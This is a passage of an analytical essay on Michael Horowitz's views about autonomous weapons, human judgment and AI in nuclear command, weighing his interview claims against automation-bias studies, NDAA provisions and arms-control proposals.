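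Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready for autonomous weapons. A weapon designer would want an algorithm trained on specialised data for a very specific task, such as recognising Chinese fighters, not "Claude trained on the slop of the Internet". He did not see how anyone would fit the necessary computing power into a missile. It was also unclear how to test a language model for a job where mistakes kill people, so he doubted that such a weapon would pass the Pentagon's own review. Anthropic had offered to help make its technology ready, which in his view made the escalation more puzzling.

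These judgments date from March 2026, and some will probably become outdated sooner than others. Models become more reliable with each release, and developers keep shrinking capable ones to run on smaller machines. Testing is likely to remain a problem for longer, because a general-purpose model can respond to a battlefield in far more ways than a tank detector can. Horowitz's preference for narrow software may also still hold after general-purpose models are ready for use in weapons, since a missile gains little from their wider abilities.

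Schneider asked about a compromise then under discussion, in which a company would supply AI only through the cloud (from its remote servers) and not at the "edge" (on the weapon itself). Horowitz was "reasonably sympathetic" to the idea. An autonomous weapon has to work after losing its data link, so a model that runs only on remote servers cannot control one. A company that disliked autonomous weapons could therefore sell cloud access for planning and logistics without having to police each use.

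The distinction is useful for drones in Ukraine, where links fail constantly, but it is weaker as a general rule. Horowitz said that without continuous human oversight there is "by definition" no cloud access, but the Pentagon's definition only requires that no human intervenes after activation. A weapon could stay connected to a server and still choose its own targets, especially against an enemy that cannot jam it. A cloud model could also draw up a target list before launch for a simple onboard program to carry out. The company's software would then have done the most important part of the selection without being in a weapon. Horowitz limited his endorsement to "where the technology is right now".

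### Which loop the human is in

Horowitz told Schneider that human involvement on the battlefield "actually has nothing to do with" Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Commanders must separately obey the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's rules on the use of force. They have to distinguish military targets from civilians, and they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply equally to a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile and an autonomous drone.

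The main point holds, because repealing the directive would not make it legal to use a weapon without considering whom it might kill. But "nothing to do with" goes too far. The directive also requires weapons to be designed to allow appropriate human judgment, and a commander cannot comply with the law using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

In his November 2025 podcast with the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz said that when American leaders promise a "human in the loop", they mean the operational loop, in which a person is responsible for the decision to use force. He said they don't mean that a person supervises each weapon at the tactical level until it hits: "After a soldier fires a gun, we don't require supervision over the bullet."

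He blamed the confusion partly on the war on terrorism. American drones circled over enemies who could not jam them, so operators could watch a missile all the way to its target. He expected that to be rare in a war with China, where jamming would often cut the link.

The bullet is an awkward comparison, though, because it can't change its target, so the soldier who aims it has made every choice. A drone searching for tanks selects its target after launch, and it can select the wrong one even when the commander's choice was right. Horowitz's radar-seeking missile is a closer comparison, because it too can find the wrong object. The commander's responsibility then depends on how well they can predict what the weapon will find, which gets harder as the search area and flight time grow. A ten-second flight towards a tank column and a six-hour patrol over a province both have a human in the operational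 loop, but Horowitz's distinction gives no way to tell at what point between them a commander stops making a real decision.

### Is a more accurate weapon a better one?

Schneider compared autonomous weapons to Waymo's driverless cars and asked what the ethical objection would be if a drone performed better than a sleep-deprived soldier. Horowitz replied that the ethical arguments against such a weapon "are not that persuasive, frankly", provided that a human remains responsible and accountable. He said that a system that hits a specific target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old "seems like a better weapon system". He complained that people confuse moral objections with doubts about whether the weapons would work.

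This is a strong argument, within its limits. Accuracy matters a great deal to civilians near a target, and humans make terrible mistakes under stress. Horowitz recalled on Big Technology Podcast that the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an error he thought an algorithm might have caught.

But this argument assumes that somebody has chosen the target correctly. In the same interview Horowitz said that deciding whether an individual is a lawful combatant would be "super hard" for an algorithm. A soldier may be surrendering or wounded, and a civilian may be carrying a rifle to guard his sheep. So his case is much better for weapons that attack tanks, ships and radars than for those that attack people.

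Campaigners object even to a weapon that makes no mistakes, because they think a machine that sorts people by their sensor readings and kills those who match treats them as objects. A human attacker can recognise another person and hold back. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar principle in May 2026, when he told Air Force cadets that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." ARI (2026) and two other groups quoted him in a letter to Congress on 3 June.

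Horowitz could accept Vance's sentence as it stands, since in his account a commander does make the decision. The letter's signatories went further and asked Congress to require a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. Someone who shares Horowitz's view can answer that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and that being killed by a shell is no more dignified than being killed by a drone. This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely undignified, but a weaker one to people who think artillery already kills too impersonally and don't want the rest of the killing in war to be automated.

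Accountability is the harder problem for Horowitz, because his moral argument depends on it. Suppose a trained classifier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in a way no test revealed. The commander followed procedure, the programmers never chose the bus, and the testers approved the weapon in good faith. Officials can still name a responsible officer, but it would be unfair to punish anyone for an error nobody could foresee. Yet if nobody is punished, the promise of accountability is empty. Armies already face this problem with faulty missiles, and it will come up more often if weapons make more of the choices.

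Schneider asked what these legal protections are worth when a defence secretary tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general remains to object. "That's not an AI issue then," Horowitz answered. "That's a Pentagon-following-the-law issue." He said it might be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, but not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

Horowitz was right that a lawless leader can do plenty of harm with ordinary missiles, but autonomy reduces the number of people such a leader needs. Soldiers sometimes refuse or leak unlawful orders, and replacing those soldiers with software removes that check. Horowitz had made a similar point on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, where he worried that autocracies would use AI to "cut people out" because they do not trust their own citizens. That would also be a danger in a democracy whose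 leaders have begun to ignore the law. A company worried about this could reasonably sell the Pentagon help with intelligence reports but refuse to help with autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did.

Horowitz is confident in the United States largely because he thinks militaries want weapons that work, an argument he also made in office. According to the notes to the Road to Accountable AI episode, he said that militaries are in some ways more motivated than any other institution to govern AI well, but that speed, effectiveness and meaningful human control can conflict.

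### Putting human control into law

ARI proposed a more specific rule than the one in the letter. Congress would require a pause of at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it and they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay, presumably including the Phalanx, would be exempt.

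ARI bases the five-second pause on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture, and they gain little after about seven. One of ARI's sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who have a simpler task than someone judging whether a blip is an enemy aircraft. ARI also argues that Patriot operators with ten seconds or less could not exercise real control, and by that standard five seconds looks too short. ARI acknowledges that the pause would guarantee nothing without training and well-designed displays.

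Jamming is the bigger difficulty. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot use a pause, whether it lasts five seconds or five minutes. If a human picked the target before the link failed, that might count as the decision under the rule. If the drone was supposed to find its own target, commanders would have to waive the rule or not use the drone. In a war with heavy jamming, they would probably waive it routinely. The pause makes more sense where links are good and people are tempted to approve whatever the machine suggests. Horowitz thought that temptation was more dangerous among senior leaders than among soldiers.

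The Senate Armed Services Committee chose an approach closer to Horowitz's. Its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June, requires that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, with a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

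The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as the Arms Control Association explains, tries to elaborate on it with practical requirements. Weapons must:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safes that permit manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of how they selected targets.

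The records would help with accountability, because investigators could see why a drone attacked a bus. Supervision and intervention are harder to reconcile with a weapon that has lost its link to its operator. Much will depend on whether the final text requires that an operator can always intervene, or only that the weapon has the necessary controls when the link works. The requirements that the association describes don't include a minimum decision time.

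The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which fits poorly with Horowitz's view that self-interest will make the military test carefully.

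Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress does not appear to have settled on a final text by early December 2026. Until it does, the Pentagon can change its rule on human judgment without a vote in Congress.

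## Over-trust in AI advice and war at machine speed: the nuclear interview of May 2026

Horowitz told Schneider in March 2026 that he worried less about AI in weapons than about AI advising senior leaders. He applied that concern to nuclear weapons in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an episode of the *Texas National Security Review* podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) released on 13 May. The interview was recorded well before its release. Horowitz said he was speaking just after the end of New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, which expired in February. He was there to discuss his article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026).

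Some people think AI could make a nuclear crisis safer, because software that spots a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. More people expect the opposite, because algorithms make mistakes and people misjudge how far to trust them. Horowitz thinks both could be right at different times. His article describes what he calls a notional model, in which users trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about the right amount. One difficulty is that developers keep changing AI systems, so users may learn the faults of one version just as the next arrives.

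### Treating 80% as 95%

Automation bias means trusting an algorithm more than its known accuracy warrants. Horowitz gave the example of an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that users treat as 85%, 90% or 95% accurate. Over 100 alerts, users who assume 95% accuracy expect five mistakes but get 20.

Better algorithms can make over-trust worse. Horowitz said that nobody relies on an algorithm that does no better than a coin flip, but people stop questioning one that is right nine times out of ten.

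Believing even 80% of nuclear warning alerts could be far too trusting. Suppose a system checks 10,000 sensor readings, only one of which shows a real launch, and has an 80% chance of classifying each one correctly. It will raise about 2,000 false alarms and at most one true one. A real warning system would have to be much more accurate, but because attacks are so rare, most of its alarms could still be false.

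That rarity also means developers must train such a system on simulated attacks. Horowitz replied that human operators learn from the same simulations, and that the right question is "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" He is right that people make mistakes too, but they may also catch the machine's mistakes, and a comparison of error rates alone would miss that. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction.

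### The aircraft experiment

On the podcast, Horowitz cited an experiment he ran with Lauren Kahn, who also studies military AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

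Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

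People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when given AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with an intermediate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Background combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate their understanding.

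The curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they trusted the AI too much. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The appendix has more direct evidence. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the researchers did not assign anyone's background, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too.

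Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because the people who identify aircraft are fairly junior, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to perform differently. A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), suggests that future officers do differ. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

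The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested, while the public group barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

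West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may explain some of the gap. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, or trusting an algorithm less than it deserves. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants already agreed with the AI and kept their correct answer, which is not a rejection of its advice.

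Neither experiment shows how often a general or a president would trust AI too much. Commanders have staff to consult and usually more than ten seconds, but they also face fatigue, rivalries and the possibility of killing people by mistake. The surveys show that over-trust varies between groups and that military education might reduce it. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors, and recommend better design and procedures as well as training.

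### The leaders nobody trains

Horowitz worries most about senior leaders, whom neither experiment tested. These leaders increasingly rely on decision support systems, which gather information and suggest actions for a commander to choose from. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, puts information from public and classified sources on a dashboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps using Maven before 2026 needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

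Soldiers have procedures and training to limit over-trust, and their own lives are at stake. Horowitz told Schneider that these protections "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders". A defence secretary who believes a misleading dashboard is unlikely to be hurt by the result. If Maven also replaces most of the staff who used to compile the information, fewer people will be able to notice when it is wrong.

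On the podcast, Horowitz also described the opposite danger, that leaders who reached the top through their own expertise may dismiss an algorithm that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it. Horowitz said that whether a leader trusted AI too much or too little would depend on the person and the situation, which makes the risk hard to predict.

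His remedy was "AI literacy for everybody", meaning a working knowledge of what different systems can do, not the ability to code. He praised the Army, Navy and Air Force academies for teaching AI in courses on leadership and future war as well as in computer science. But their graduates will take decades to reach the highest ranks. Horowitz saw the next ten years or so as the problem, because many leaders will lack that background, but he did not say how to train them. Nobody can order a president to take a course, so rules that make staff report a tool's error rate along with its advice might be easier to enforce.

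### Who can afford to wait

Interviewers often ask Horowitz about war at "machine speed", meaning faster than people can make decisions. He distinguishes tactical speed from operational speed. At the tactical level, autonomous aircraft might fight faster than human pilots, but on a mission that a human gave them. Operational speed would mean handing an algorithm a whole campaign. His example was the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific letting software choose the targets, sensors and weapons in a war against a large country. The software would then replace the commander's judgment, and an accident might lead to escalation.

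A commander could move from one to the other without deciding to. If hundreds of fast tactical fights each produce new recommendations, approving them may become a formality.

The nuclear danger depends on whether a country has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. A government confident that it can retaliate does not have to react within minutes, however fast the enemy moves. Its enemy knows this, so deterrence should hold.

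A government without that confidence may fear that a fast attack, even one with conventional weapons, will kill its leaders before they can give an order. It then has reason to adopt "launch on warning", firing when its sensors indicate an attack instead of waiting for the impact. It might also "pre-delegate", authorizing local commanders in advance to launch. Both policies make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war, and neither requires putting AI in charge of the weapons.

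Horowitz's clearest example of a country that might be tempted by automation was North Korea, although he admitted he had "no idea what North Korea actually thinks". His article adds Pakistan. He was much less worried about the United States, which he said wants no AI in the core of its nuclear command.

He then raised a serious problem for his own argument. Russia and China have feared for decades that an American strike could destroy their leadership, and he thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly to make retaliation more certain. If AI makes conventional weapons fast and accurate enough, every nuclear power except the United States and perhaps Britain and France might feel insecure. Russia and China, two of the three largest nuclear powers, would then have reason to take risks, rather than only one or two small nuclear powers.

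Trinkunas and Lin, who edited the roundtable in which his article appeared, take this possibility seriously. They argue in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that new technologies may achieve effects once reserved for nuclear weapons, which creates a reason to strike first. They suggest that cheap sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional missiles could together threaten mobile nuclear launchers.

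Horowitz explains in his article why such a strike would be difficult. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once across a large country and pass their positions to its weapons, and the launchers could move before the weapons arrived. Tracking submarines in real time would also be difficult, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. These obstacles should discourage an attacker but may not reassure the defender, because Horowitz's theory depends on how confident a government feels, and that confidence could collapse long before the technology works.

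Secure forces may not guarantee that leaders will wait, either. During the Cold War the United States had missile submarines that could survive an attack, yet it kept the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning. Second-strike capability allows leaders to wait, but they may still fear losing part of their arsenal.

### Autocrats, automation and control

Horowitz worries that autocrats will use AI to cut out people they distrust. He extends this worry to nuclear weapons, whether or not a country's second strike is secure. A leader who fears that officers might refuse a nuclear order has a motive to automate their jobs. Horowitz pointed to Xi Jinping's consolidation of control over China's military.

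Horowitz calls Russia his "wild card". The little evidence available suggests that it too is sceptical about machines deciding on a launch. But during the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that might wait near an enemy's coast.

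But Horowitz also argued that leaders of every kind want control. He cited the political scientist Dan Reiter, his former undergraduate adviser, who argues that leaders keep ways out of a crisis because they want the final say over going to war. A leader who let AI decide on a launch would give up that final say. Horowitz thought this desire had so far been stronger than the temptation to automate.

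The two arguments apply to different people in the chain, so the second is only partly reassuring. An autocrat's desire for control protects against AI replacing him, but he can keep the launch decision and still use AI to replace the officers who assess the warning or carry out the order. He would then have more personal control than before, and there would be no officer like Petrov to doubt the alarm.

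### Promises that are hard to check

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons:

- In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them.
- The United States, Britain and France made a joint statement in July 2022 in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
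- Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A former White House official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea of the American promise "weird" in 2021, and that it got into the review almost because they had bigger things to argue about. Congress later supported the principle in section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

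The same official still wanted AI throughout warning and detection, with only the decision to launch reserved for the president. Horowitz thinks some use of AI in nuclear systems is inevitable because nuclear commanders share sensors with conventional forces that are already adopting it. He also pointed out that a country could adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate launch authority and still believe it had human control. Giving a president five minutes to act on an AI warning would formally satisfy the promise of human control.

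Sheena Chestnut Greitens, one of the podcast's hosts, asked how much the promises were worth, noting that the Biden–Xi readout was only a couple of sentences long. Horowitz has doubted for years that anyone could verify a binding agreement. Countries will not let a rival inspect the software in their nuclear systems, and even agreeing on counting missiles was hard during the Cold War. A country could also change its software the day after an inspection. Horowitz expects verification to become harder as AI spreads into every military system.

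He sees more hope in confidence-building measures, which are less formal steps to prevent accidental war. His article suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on a Cold War deal between the American and Soviet navies, under which countries would share information about autonomous systems they deploy. It also proposes a wider pledge of human control over launches, but concedes that countries unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, whose pledges would matter most, may refuse to sign.

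By November 2026, Perry World House, the institute Horowitz directs, was looking for such measures. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards.

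### Small risks that add up

Asked about verification, Horowitz volunteered that he might be wrong because militaries may add AI in many small ways, each "pretty good, not perfect", and the systems may interact to create a danger nobody can measure. He associated this idea with Scott Sagan, a political scientist known for his work on nuclear accidents. Horowitz's article discusses the related "normal accident" theory, which holds that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. But he was impatient with the objection, asking "what are we even talking about?" if nobody can say what the risk is.

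If ten tools are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. But they may not fail independently. One bad sensor reading could feed into several tools, and a commander might take their agreement as confirmation and trust the result more.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who warned against rushing weapons tests, considers this kind of problem more important than launch authority. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), from September 2026, he warned that the worst nuclear risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true". Much of that AI would be in conventional systems, outside the nuclear chain of command. He called the Biden–Xi agreement an important starting point, but said the interactions between these systems were poorly understood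 and would become harder to untangle.

Shanahan does not quantify the risk either, but he describes how it could arise, which answers Horowitz's complaint. His account also weakens Horowitz's assumption that militaries will field only systems that pass their tests, because ten tools can each pass separately and still mislead a commander when used together. Testing the tools in combination, with some deliberately fed false data, would be a better check.

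### "An excuse to go slow"

Horowitz ended the interview by insisting that none of this was "an excuse to go slow". He repeated his complaint that the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly, and said that critics mistake experiments and prototypes for evidence of disaster. He said it was time to "hit the accelerator" on uses of AI that have proved effective, "whether in the nuclear realm or not".

Acceleration is compatible with his warnings about over-trust because it is limited to uses that have proved effective. A tested tool that gives leaders more time in a crisis is worth having, and delaying it could leave them with less time. His argument about second strikes is harder to reconcile with acceleration. The faster and more accurate American conventional forces become, the more reason Russia, China and North Korea have to fear losing their leaders in a first strike. The United States could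 therefore push them towards launch on warning even if it kept AI out of its own launch decisions.

Slow adoption may also have a diplomatic benefit. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries adopt AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than how fast AI itself advances, and that slow adoption makes agreements worth pursuing now. If the Pentagon took the advice of Horowitz, Perry World House's director, and other militaries followed, there would be less time to reach those agreements.
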